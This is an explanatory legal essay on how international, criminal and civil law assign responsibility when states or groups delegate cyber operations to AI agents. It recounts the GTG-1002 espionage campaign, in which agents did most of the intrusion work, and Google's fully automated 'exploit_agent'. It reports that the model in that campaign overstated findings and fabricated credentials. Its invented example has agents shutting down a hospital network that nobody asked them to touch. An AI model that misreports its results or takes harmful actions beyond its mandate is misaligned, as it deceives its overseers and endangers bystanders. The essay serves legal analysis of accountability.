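# Assigning legal and state responsibility for operations delegated to AI agents

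## Delegated operations and the kinds of responsibility the law recognises

Responsibility for an operation carried out by AI agents is a question for international law, criminal law and civil liability law. An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person dictating each one. States, companies and armed groups can now give agents work that used to need a team of people, such as breaking into a network or hiring someone for an errand. If the operation harms somebody, a court, a government or a military legal adviser has to work out who is responsible, using rules developed for people who give, obey or exceed orders.

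AI agents already carry out such operations. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had misused its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic wrote that the group used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves" (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*). It estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, against about thirty targets. Governments also openly want this capability. The US cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, cited in Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, promises to rapidly adopt agentic AI for network defence and disruption.

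### What delegation involves

A person who delegates an operation to AI agents sets a goal, gives the agents tools and access, and lets them choose the steps. Someone who tells an agent to copy the files on a network does not know which machines it will enter or what it will try if a password fails. That person sees at most part of the work, such as a request for approval, a summary, or perhaps a log they do not have time to read.

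Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, acknowledge that "agentic" AI has no agreed definition. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the goal and the surroundings, independence in execution and the ability to adapt. For a lawyer, their more useful point is that in current systems people set the broad goals and agents pursue them. Every such agent therefore has a deployer, the person or body that set it to work.

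Finding the deployer can still be hard, because agents pass tasks to other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents working among people, describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers when agents trigger one another. It leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the act or the deploying organisation should be held responsible. Large numbers of agents add to the difficulty. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite a case in which 17,000 human operators controlled roughly one and a half million agents, an average of nearly ninety each.

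### An invented example

Suppose State A is at war with State B. Someone on A's side gives a fleet of AI agents the task of copying files from B's military logistics network. The agents take 6,000 actions and stop for human approval six times. They pay an unsuspecting courier in B to deliver a device. They also shut down a hospital network, and patients die. Nobody asked for the shutdown, and none of the six approvals concerned it.

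The example has three versions. State A's cyber unit runs the agents in version 1, a contractor runs them in version 2, and a volunteer hacker group runs them in version 3. The agents' 6,000 actions, the courier and the deaths are the same in all three, but who runs the agents can be enough to determine whether State A is responsible.

### Four levels of supervision

The versions fix who ran the agents. How closely those people supervised them is a separate fact, and it can take four forms:

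1. A person approves every consequential action. An agent proposes to pay the courier, and no money moves until an operator agrees.
2. A person approves only at stage boundaries. The operator agrees that the agents may go from mapping the network to entering it, and later from entering to copying. Everything in between happens without a decision by anyone.
3. A person watches and can stop the agents. An officer follows a live log with a stop control to hand, and the agents do not wait for an answer.
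4. Nobody watches while the agents run. The operator launches them in the evening and reads the result in the morning.

With six approvals in 6,000 actions, the example sits at level 2. A deployer would prefer that to level 1 because, if every action were consequential and an operator spent thirty seconds on each, approving them all would take fifty hours. Some actions, such as listing the contents of a folder, are not consequential, while others, such as switching off a hospital's network, plainly are. Somebody has to decide beforehand which actions count as consequential, and agents may reach situations that this person did not foresee.

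The levels describe how supervision was set up, which may differ from what people did. An operator who clicks "approve" thousands of times without reading is only formally providing level 1 supervision. A stop control is of little use if the harmful step takes two seconds.

### Three kinds of responsibility

A state is responsible for an internationally wrongful act when the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution here means the legal finding that conduct counts as the state's own, as distinct from tracing who was technically behind an operation. The two conditions come from Article 2 of the ILC articles, the standard statement of the law on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission (ILC) completed in 2001. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with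 commentaries* (2001) quotes the International Court of Justice on Iran's responsibility over the US embassy staff in Tehran. The Court asked how far the acts were legally Iran's, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

Article 2 does not require damage or intent to harm. Particular rules may require one or the other, as the ban on genocide requires intent, but otherwise, according to the commentary, "it is only the act of a State that matters". An omission can suffice. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court found it enough that Albania knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody.

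The articles contain no general requirement of intent. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* therefore goes too far on attribution when it argues that attribution and related doctrines depend on identifiable human intent, so that automated action unsettles their foundations. The articles do require human conduct, since an "act of the State", according to the commentary, must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. In version 1, the members of the cyber unit met this requirement when they set the goal and launched the agents. It is harder to say whether the hospital shutdown, which none of them chose, also counts as A's conduct.

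Criminal responsibility attaches to individuals and requires both conduct and a mental element, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence depending on the crime. An operator who wanted the hospital offline is in a very different position from one who never knew that the agents had found it. A person can also be criminally responsible without performing the harmful act. The law may treat someone who uses a blameless person to commit a crime as its perpetrator, and it may hold a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates.

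The third kind is the deployer's civil liability, the duty to compensate people who suffered loss. It usually requires fault, most often carelessness, and damage that the fault caused, though many legal systems impose liability without fault for some dangerous activities and defective products. With AI agents, the difficulty is proving fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that the law of civil wrongs assumes either a simple tool that a legal person controls or a highly autonomous person with their own legal status. An AI agent is neither. A company that deployed one with reasonable care may argue that it was not careless, and the injured person then has to find an earlier failure, for example in testing or in the access the company granted.

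These kinds of responsibility are independent of each other. Under Article 58 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the articles do not affect the individual responsibility of people who act for a state. If a commander in version 1 had ordered the attack on the hospital, the state would owe reparation, the commander could stand trial, and the families might have a civil claim, although state immunity would often block it. If instead nobody intended or foresaw the shutdown, State A may be responsible although no individual is guilty of a crime. In version 3, a volunteer may be guilty of a crime while State A, which had nothing to do with the group, is not responsible. If the volunteers took reasonable care and had no criminal state of mind, no one may be responsible for the deaths. Lawyers call such a case a responsibility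 gap, meaning a wrong for which no person, or no state, meets the legal conditions for responsibility.

### The standing of the ILC articles, and what they leave out

The 59 articles are not a treaty. The Commission described them as a mixture of codification, which writes down rules states already accept, and "progressive development", which proposes new ones. The UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in December 2001 and has since debated whether to turn them into a treaty. An article is binding as custom where it restates customary international law (the general practice that states follow because they regard it as law) and only persuasive where it goes further.

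States disagree about where that boundary runs. In the UN debate of October 2025, the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) held that certain articles go beyond existing custom. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) referred to "diverging views" on the same point but called the articles a trusted guide. Both governments opposed negotiating a treaty because they feared it would unsettle rules that states already accept. Other delegations wanted a treaty for legal certainty, according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. That December the Assembly adopted a further resolution on the articles, and it will return to the question of a treaty in 2028. On cyber operations, the African Union affirmed in 2024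 that the customary rules on state responsibility are those reflected in the articles, subject to any special rules of attribution that may emerge, according to *State responsibility*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE. A legal adviser can still work with the articles, since courts cite them often and the two conditions of Article 2 rest on decades of earlier case law, but an argument that depends on one of the less settled articles also needs support from state practice.

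The articles set out the general conditions and consequences of state responsibility, but other rules determine what states must or must not do. For example, whether shutting down a hospital network in wartime is unlawful depends chiefly on the law of armed conflict. The articles do not cover the responsibility of international organisations, individuals or non-state groups.

That last omission matters most in version 3. The volunteer hackers cannot themselves be the responsible party under the articles. Their conduct is covered only if it counts as a state's, for instance because the group acted on A's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts dispute how much control that takes. The articles do attribute an insurgent movement's earlier conduct to the state if the movement becomes the government, but that rule is of little use for hackers who never sought to govern. If the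 link to A fails, the remaining options are criminal law for the members and, perhaps, a claim that A neglected its due diligence duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists these bodies of law in its discussion of cyber proxies, groups that conduct operations on a state's behalf, and warns that international law has important limitations in constraining them.

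### Why the agent is never the defendant

No legal system now holds an AI agent itself responsible, though doing so might seem to close a gap in responsibility. Under current law, according to *Operational Agency*, an AI system is property and has neither rights nor duties. Patrick (2026) writes in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* that a bot in Australia likewise has no legal personality and cannot go to prison. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over natural persons only.

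*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve US states since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, bar them from legal personhood or do something similar. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

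Argentina has moved furthest the other way. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run and that could own assets without human shareholders. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the most autonomous form would still need a human legal representative, and that a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the bill was still in a Senate committee on 11 August.

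Responsibility for an AI agent's actions currently falls on a person, a company or a state. The debate over legal personhood for AI is about whether it would close a gap in accountability or create one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the Argentine plan, arguing that taking an accountable human out of a company's decisions creates the very gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied that a legal category would give regulators a named structure to deal with. Harari has the stronger argument on killings and sabotage, because the threat of prosecution does not deter software and a shell company may have no assets worth claiming. Lawrence Solum, who wrote about legal personhood for AI three decades ago, says in an interview broadcast by WVXU (2026) that a legislature could let AI systems sue, be sued and own shares at any time, but that today's models lack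 the capacities that criminal guilt presupposes.

### The order of questions

An investigator or legal adviser who has an incident like the hospital shutdown on the desk should take the questions in this order:

1. What happened, and who deployed, instructed and supervised the agents?
2. Does the conduct count as a state's?
3. If so, did it break a rule that bound that state, and does anything excuse the breach?
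4. Which individuals are criminally responsible?
5. How far does the level of supervision change each of these answers?

Each version of the example leads to a different rule of attribution, so choosing the right rule first requires knowing who ran the agents. A single technical discovery will not settle that. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings on which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and argues that none of these entails another. For example, State A's software may turn up in State B's network because A's cyber unit used it or because a volunteer stole it and used it.

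Attribution comes before breach because obligations belong to particular parties. A treaty binds the states that joined it, so nobody can say whether it was broken before knowing whose conduct is in issue. Only legal attribution can establish an internationally wrongful act, as a group of European and Chinese experts stresses in GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025). A technical trace or a minister's public accusation is not a substitute. Under Article 49 of the ILC articles, an injured state may take countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be unlawful, only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. If B suspends a treaty obligation towards A over something done by volunteers unconnected to A, B itself commits a wrong.

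Prosecutors in version 3 can skip the second question because criminal responsibility does not require a finding against a state. They must still address the law on which the third question depends, since an attack on a hospital is a war crime only if it violated the law of armed conflict. Civil claims rest on the same facts and can proceed at the same time.

Supervision comes last because it has no legal test of its own. It affects how the other tests apply by bearing on what a person knew, controlled or could have prevented. But the evidence of supervision has to be secured at the start, because the records most easily lost are the six approval requests, the log of 6,000 actions and the deployer's instructions to the agents.

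## Establishing who deployed, instructed and supervised the agents

An investigation into the hospital shutdown starts with engineers, who can work out which machines sent the commands, what software ran on them and when. Their work may lead to a server and, with luck, to a person. It rarely shows who employed that person or who wanted the operation, and the legal tests depend on those facts.

### Tracing, blame and legal attribution

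*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine that the activity came from, the perpetrator who started it (often the person at the keyboard) and the adversary ultimately responsible. A network defender who wants to block the traffic needs to identify only the machine, while a prosecutor needs to identify the perpetrator and a foreign ministry needs to identify the adversary. AI agents make the perpetrator harder to find because no one is at the keyboard during the operation. Investigators need to look for the deployer, who may have typed one paragraph of instructions days earlier on a computer that never connected to the victim's network.

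Governments often name a culprit in public without applying a legal test. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 such attributions, 109 of them by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. The governments used political, technical and criminal law channels as well as economic sanctions. The proof needed varies widely by channel, since prosecutors who file charges must be ready to prove them and a minister who makes a statement need not be. Among the states that have published their views on international law in cyberspace, GCSP's European and Chinese experts found none that recognises a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation. Officials signal their confidence with phrases such as "highly likely", which outsiders cannot check.

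Legal attribution compares proven facts with a rule, such as the rule that the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own. Cases seldom reach this step. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven operations that others had already attributed to states, and found comparatively strong technical attribution but almost no legal consequences or compensation.

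### The GTG-1002 campaign

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best documented case of delegation so far. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it labelled GTG-1002 targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among roughly thirty targets but gave no exact number.

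Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At their peak, the requests reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have approved each step, which rules out level 1 supervision.

People supervised the operation at level 2, making fewer decisions but important ones. They chose the targets, then decided whether to move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic does not count these decisions, but it compares the time spent in two example sequences. In one, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

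The percentage will matter less to a court than the approvals. An operator who approved entry into a government agency's network made a decision about that network, whether a person or an agent typed the commands. By the same reasoning, the operators in the invented example are tied to the entry and copying they approved, but no approval ties them to the hospital.

The public evidence of the state's role is thin. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group, describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams. All of this fits a state operation, but Anthropic names no ministry, military unit, contract or individual, and does not explain why it links the group to China. The company acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own model. The authorities it worked with may know more.

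"State-sponsored" is not a legal category. It could describe officers on duty, a company under contract or a group that merely receives money, which the law treats differently. According to GCSP's experts, providing funding or tools does not by itself make a private group's conduct attributable to the state. Anthropic's account gives a government good reason to investigate China's role, but a claimant could not use it to prove that role.

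According to the same account, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. An agent's summary therefore proves little about what happened until someone checks it against the victim's systems. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation. GCSP's experts accept AI-assisted analysis but note that it raises questions about transparency and verifiability, so a court should want the underlying records as well.

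### The attack Google described a year later

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports on a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". Google's analysts believe it ran every stage of an attack with no human in the loop. Google had not observed such an attack as late as September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

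Supervision here was at level 4, and there are no approvals to examine. A configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys, so somebody still set the system up and started it. As approvals disappear, investigators have to look earlier, at who configured the agents and what that person knew about how they would behave.

Google did not name a group or a state. It concluded that the hackers spoke Russian because the code contained comments in Russian. Stolen data on a server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. These clues are weak evidence of who the hackers were and no evidence that a state was involved. People in many countries speak Russian, a language model can write comments in any language, and attackers have planted false clues before. Parts of the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated North Korean code, but the United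 States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Anthropic could describe the human decisions and blamed a state, but it did not publish its evidence for blaming that state. Google published its evidence, which was too weak to support blaming any state, and had no human decisions during the intrusion to describe.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Instructions come closest to showing what the deployer wanted. They include the goal, the tools granted and any targets placed off limits. Prosecutors will read them for evidence of intent or recklessness. A prohibition such as "do not touch hospitals" suggests care, but it also shows that the deployer had thought of the danger. When a contractor runs the agents, investigators need both the state's instructions to the contractor and the contractor's instructions to the agents. Only the first can connect the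 state to the operation. Deployers may also lie in their instructions about who they are and why they are giving them.

A complete activity log can prove which command shut down the hospital network and when. If it also records each approval request and what the operator saw on the screen, it is the best evidence of how supervision worked in practice. Nayak and colleagues score a system's auditability at zero if no log of individual actions survives, and at one only if a body outside the deploying unit can review a retained log. Investigators can use the same standard to judge how far to trust a log, because the suspected unit may have altered it if no one else has ever held it.

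Account and payment records help identify the deployer. They show who opened an account, who paid and from where, and they may connect a volunteer group to a government budget. They can also mislead, because somebody who holds another person's authentication token can act through that person's account. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a database error at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that exposed 1.5 million of these tokens.

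Investigators trace an operation through its infrastructure, meaning the servers, addresses and software behind it, but this evidence seldom proves more than where the activity came from. UN experts agreed in 2015 that the fact that an operation originated from a state's territory or infrastructure may be insufficient to attribute it to that state. The evidence can still support a due diligence claim against the state, especially if the victim warned it and the traffic continued.

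Armed forces and agencies authorise operations through internal deployment orders. These orders can identify the unit, the commander and the permitted targets. They can also show that officers acted in an official capacity, which matters because the law does not attribute an officer's acts to the state if the officer used its systems purely for private gain. Outsiders almost never see these orders except through a leak, a defector, a captured computer or espionage.

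### Why the model provider may hold the best evidence

A model provider runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it, so every request from the agents passes through those servers. The provider may therefore hold the instructions, the model's replies, the timing and the account details together, where the deployer cannot alter them. Neither the victim nor a hosting company has comparable records. GTG-1002, for example, became public because the provider noticed it.

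The provider's records cover only its own model and may omit approvals given in the deployer's software. Some customers arrange for the provider to keep no copies, and other records expire. The provider may also face claims for failing to stop the misuse, so an investigator should ask for the original records as well as the company's account of them.

Investigators therefore need to secure the data quickly. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, a party can ask another party to have stored data preserved for at least sixty days while it prepares a formal request. China and Russia are not parties. If State B needs evidence from a provider in a third state that is also outside the convention, it depends on that state's goodwill.

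With an openly downloadable model, most of this evidence never exists. The deployer runs a copy on its own hardware, with no account, no outside record of the instructions and no company that could notice the operation and stop it. Investigators can still examine traces on the victim's network, payments and any rented servers, but only the deployer would have the complete log, if anyone kept one. Google's exploit_agent combined locally hosted models with frontier models, so the frontier model providers might have part of the record, but nobody outside the group would have all of it.

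Missing evidence mainly makes it harder to prove instructions, knowledge and supervision. Causation is easier to prove because, for example, a hospital's own systems record a shutdown. An injured state may therefore be able to prove exactly what the agents did but very little about what anyone asked them to do.

### How much proof the International Court of Justice requires

The state that brings a claim has to prove it. GCSP's experts find no support in current law for some writers' proposal that the state whose infrastructure was the source of a cyber operation should have to prove its innocence. They also find no single standard of proof across international tribunals. The usual standards range from prima facie evidence, which stands unless rebutted, through a preponderance of the evidence and clear and convincing evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

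The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for graver accusations. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had taken place and that the genocide was attributable to Serbia. On the separate claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court also rejected Serbia's argument that a state can be held responsible for genocide only after a criminal court has convicted an individual.

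State B's choice of claim therefore affects how strong its evidence must be. If B accuses A of deliberately attacking a hospital, it will probably need close to conclusive evidence of both the attack and A's role in it. The Court might accept somewhat weaker evidence for the less grave allegation that A failed to supervise its agents properly.

Circumstantial evidence can be conclusive. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British ships had struck mines in waters that Albania controlled, and Britain could hardly obtain direct proof of what Albania knew. The Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania's control of its waters did not in itself shift the burden of proof. B can argue by analogy that it should be allowed similar inferences, because A alone controls the logs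 of its cyber unit.

The 2003 Oil Platforms judgment shows how strict the test can be. The United States argued that Iran had laid the mine that struck a US warship. Other mines in the area bore serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Comments in Russian in code are much weaker evidence than matching serial numbers. A's refusal to disclose its logs might not save B's case either. In the Bosnia case, Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes, and the Court did not order it to produce the full text or openly hold the redactions against it.

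Most accusations never reach a court, and GCSP's experts disagreed about what standard of evidence applies in those cases. The Chinese experts held that a state needs evidence above some threshold before it takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence, though they doubted that anyone could define the threshold clearly. The European experts held that international law sets no particular standard outside adjudication, and that a state bears the legal risk if it acts on a mistaken attribution.

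The teams also disagreed about unlawfully obtained evidence, which matters if B's intelligence service breaks into A's cyber unit and copies the deployment order. The Chinese team would in principle not let B base a public attribution on such evidence. The Europeans would let B rely on it but hold B responsible for any unlawful break-in. The Corfu Channel judgment gives the European view some support, because the Court held that Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the mines Britain recovered.

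### Testing the three separate findings

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes separate findings on the system, the deployer and the commander, which would organise all this evidence. The technical finding requires several independent forensic markers that together show a system under the state's "effective control" carried out the operation. The operational finding requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. The command finding requires that the commander knew, or should have known, what category of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against their unlawful use.

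The separation is sound because it stops an investigator from moving straight from familiar code to a guilty government. The tests are less convincing, as the paper's own cases show. It applies them to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, to the destructive NotPetya malware of 2017, and to Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the United States attributed to China. Under them, the technical finding is strong for Stuxnet, resolved for NotPetya and weak for Volt Typhoon. On the public record, neither of the other findings is satisfied in any of the three cases.

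The proposal's main flaw is that it requires a document showing authorisation, which the NotPetya case shows is unnecessary. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the attack. If the charges are true and the officers acted in their official capacity, the operation can be attributed to Russia without proof of an order, because the GRU is a state organ. The requirement is also stricter than the International Court of Justice's standard, since the Court accepts inference. It makes better sense as a duty on deployers to create and keep an authorisation record than as a test for outsiders trying to prove what happened.

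The technical test has the opposite fault. It should be a finding about code and servers, but it includes "effective control", a legal term for the relationship between a state and a group. Forensic markers cannot establish that relationship. The command test comes from the criminal law on the responsibility of superiors, and a state can be responsible even if no commander meets it.

The proposal also works badly for contractors and volunteers, because it assumes that a state deployed the system. In version 2 of the example, an official may have instructed the contractor who deployed the agents, and a finding that covered only the deployer would leave out the official. Investigators should record separately who supplied the system, who deployed it, who instructed the deployer and who supervised the agents while they ran, and note whether each answer rests on a document or an inference.

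### The evidence in the invented example

The table covers a case in which State B's investigators collect the evidence and the agents ran on a provider's model. If the agents had run on a downloaded model, the table would not include the provider's copies.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to copy the logistics files | The deployer and perhaps the provider | The purpose of the operation, and that nobody asked for the hospital shutdown | Who stood behind the author of the instruction |
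| Log of the 6,000 actions | The deployer, with partial copies at the provider and on B's networks | That the agents shut down the hospital network, and when | Whether anybody read the log in time |
| Six approval requests and the replies | The deployer | Level 2 supervision, and what the operators knew at each stage | Any knowledge of the hospital, which no request mentioned |
| Account and billing records | The provider and banks | Who opened and paid for the account | Who used it, if the holder was a front or the access key was stolen |
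| The courier's messages and payment | The courier and a payment service | That the courier suspected nothing, and where the money came from | Whether any person chose to use a courier |
| Servers and software | Hosting companies and B's network staff | The route of the operation and the territory it used, which supports a due diligence claim | Who operated the servers |
| Order to the cyber unit (version 1), contract and tasking (version 2), or messages between volunteers and officials (version 3) | State A, the contractor or the volunteers | The link to State A, and who authorised the operation | Whether anyone foresaw harm to a hospital |
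| Medical and technical records | The hospital | Whether the shutdown caused the deaths | Who is responsible for the shutdown |

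## Agents run by a state's own forces or agencies

In version 1 of the example, State A's cyber unit runs the agents. State B has less to prove here than it would against a contractor or volunteers, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not the government ordered it. The rules are in Articles 4, 5 and 7 of the ILC articles, none of which mentions machines. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether B would attribute to A the officers' decision to launch the agents or the agents' own act of shutting down the hospital network.

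### Organs, public powers and excess of authority

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's conduct, whatever the organ's function or rank. Organs include any person or body with that status under the state's own law and, under international law, groups that depend completely on the state. B would have to show that the cyber unit is an organ of A and that its members were acting in that role. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice applied the rule to Ugandan soldiers who had killed and looted in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It held that their military status and function made their conduct Uganda's, and it rejected the contention that they had acted outside an official role.

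Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have governmental powers under the state's law, such as a private company that runs prisons. It applies only when the body was using those powers at the time. In *Jan de Nul v. Egypt* (2008), a dispute between Belgian dredging companies and the Suez Canal Authority, the arbitrators accepted that the authority had governmental powers, since it issued rules on navigation and collected canal charges. But it had dealt with the dredgers like any customer negotiating a contract, so Article 5 did not attribute its conduct to Egypt.

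Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), gives an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. If a state's law authorises a private company to carry out an offensive operation against another state, the operation counts as the authorising state's. The same would be true if State A had set up its cyber unit as a separate corporation with statutory power to attack foreign networks.

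Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ or an empowered body is attributed to the state even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acted in its official capacity. The classic case is Caire, decided in 1929. Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When they failed, they took him to a barracks and later killed him. No one had authorised any of this, but Mexico was held responsible because the officers wore uniform and used army premises.

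Purely private conduct falls outside the rule. In *Yeager v. Iran* (1987), the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for guards who seized a traveller's cash while performing customs duties at an airport, but not for an airline employee who took extra money for himself.

A second rule applies in wartime. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024) reports in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that some commentators think this includes acts soldiers commit as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting for the state. The International Court of Justice treated the general rule as customary law in the Congo case, so it would bind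 A even if A had not joined the Protocol. It is unsettled whether the rule covers purely private acts.

### Why version 1 looks simple

The cyber unit belongs to A's armed forces, and its members launched the agents as part of their work. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, considers it beyond doubt that hostilities a state's armed forces conduct with AI are attributable to that state. Haataja would also attribute to the state the conduct of the officials who bought the system and, if they worked inside a state organ, of the people who designed and programmed it. B needs to know only that the unit ran the operation, not which officer typed the instruction.

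A's best reply would be that its officers did not shut down the hospital. They asked for logistics files and approved six steps, none of which concerned a hospital. A would argue that software took the harmful step, and that software is neither a state organ nor a person. The International Law Commission's requirement of some human action or omission gives this argument some support.

### Boutin's search for the human decision

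In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) infers from that requirement that a person's conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. If an operator had no real influence over the outcome, there is no conduct by the operator to attribute. She then examines four kinds of system to find the person whose choices did shape the outcome.

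For Boutin, a soldier who uses object recognition as a visual aid, and can also see the target directly, remains the person whose conduct matters for state responsibility. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode may be able to abort an attack but has little time and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin relies on the commanders or politicians who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. When software recommends targets, the operator's conduct is enough if the operator really exercises judgement, but if approval has become a formality, Boutin looks to the people who chose to adopt the system.

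The hospital shutdown most resembles the air defence case. People in the unit chose to launch agents that could move between networks and decided how rarely the agents would stop for approval. Those choices are human conduct, and they contributed to the shutdown. A's reply therefore fails even under the theory most favourable to it.

Boutin's fourth category is speculative. It covers future systems that evolve beyond human control and that people might regard as independent, perhaps sentient. The link to any human conduct could then be "too vague and weak" to support attribution. Boutin suggests that the machine's conduct could still be attributed directly to the state, as that of an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, which is the test in Article 8. She dislikes this solution because it implies that machines are independent subjects, and she would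 rather preserve the human role. Overall, she concludes that states face no responsibility gap.

Critics have made Boutin's position sound weaker than it is. Her text does not support Rohit Gupta's claim, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), that she "absolves the state" in the fourth case. Gaeta describes that case as a weapon operating without any possibility of intervention, but Boutin's own description is much more remote from present technology. A system that runs unattended after launch fits her air defence category better. Even at supervision level 4, where nobody watches the agents, she would attribute the operation to A through the people who deployed them.

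### Gaeta's objection to causation

Gaeta argues that attribution is a legal operation that assigns a person's acts to a state because that person was performing a state function. She therefore rejects the premise that human conduct must have caused the breach. She relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports to the International Law Commission shaped the rules and who wrote that attribution has nothing to do with natural causality. The Commission's commentary likewise bases attribution on legal criteria and not merely on a factual causal link. If members of the armed forces carry out an attack, it is the state's attack whatever weapon they use, and an AI system is a means of warfare like any other.

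She also finds Boutin's categories inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy an air defence system is enough to attribute its actions in automatic mode to the state, it should be enough for a more autonomous system too. Boutin could answer that influence weakens gradually, but she does not say at what point it would become too weak for attribution.

Gaeta supports her view with the wording of the law of armed conflict. Its rules on attacks, including those that protect hospitals, bind the warring parties directly, so a party cannot avoid them by removing the soldier from the process. Some other rules depend on a person holding a particular role. Treaties on rescue at sea, for example, require states to place a duty on the master of a ship, and lawyers already debate whether those rules apply to a ship with no master on board.

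Gaeta's argument on attribution is stronger, since the Commission deliberately left causation out of the test. Causation still matters later, because some rules prohibit a result, and B must then show that A's conduct caused it. Separating attribution from causation helps B, since A cannot deny that the operation was its own merely because one step was unpredictable, and B can easily show that the shutdown would not have happened if the unit had not launched the agents. Whether unintended harm breaks a rule is a separate question.

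Gaeta also worries about evidence. States already disclose little about how they conduct attacks. Violations would be even harder to establish if states could also blame an inexplicable system and argue that its acts were therefore not theirs.

### Pacholska and the unlucky commander

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. She imagines villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. In one version, the commander asks sentries to check and then authorises fire, while in the other, a fully autonomous defence system fires without human approval.

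She argues that the state is responsible for the autonomous system's attack because the commander chose to field the system. The commander is an organ of the state, so the choice is attributed to the state under Article 4, and under Article 7 this holds even if the commander exceeded orders. B would not need to prove fault or a causal link between the choice and the deaths. By this reasoning, the decision to launch the agents in version 1 is enough to make the state responsible.

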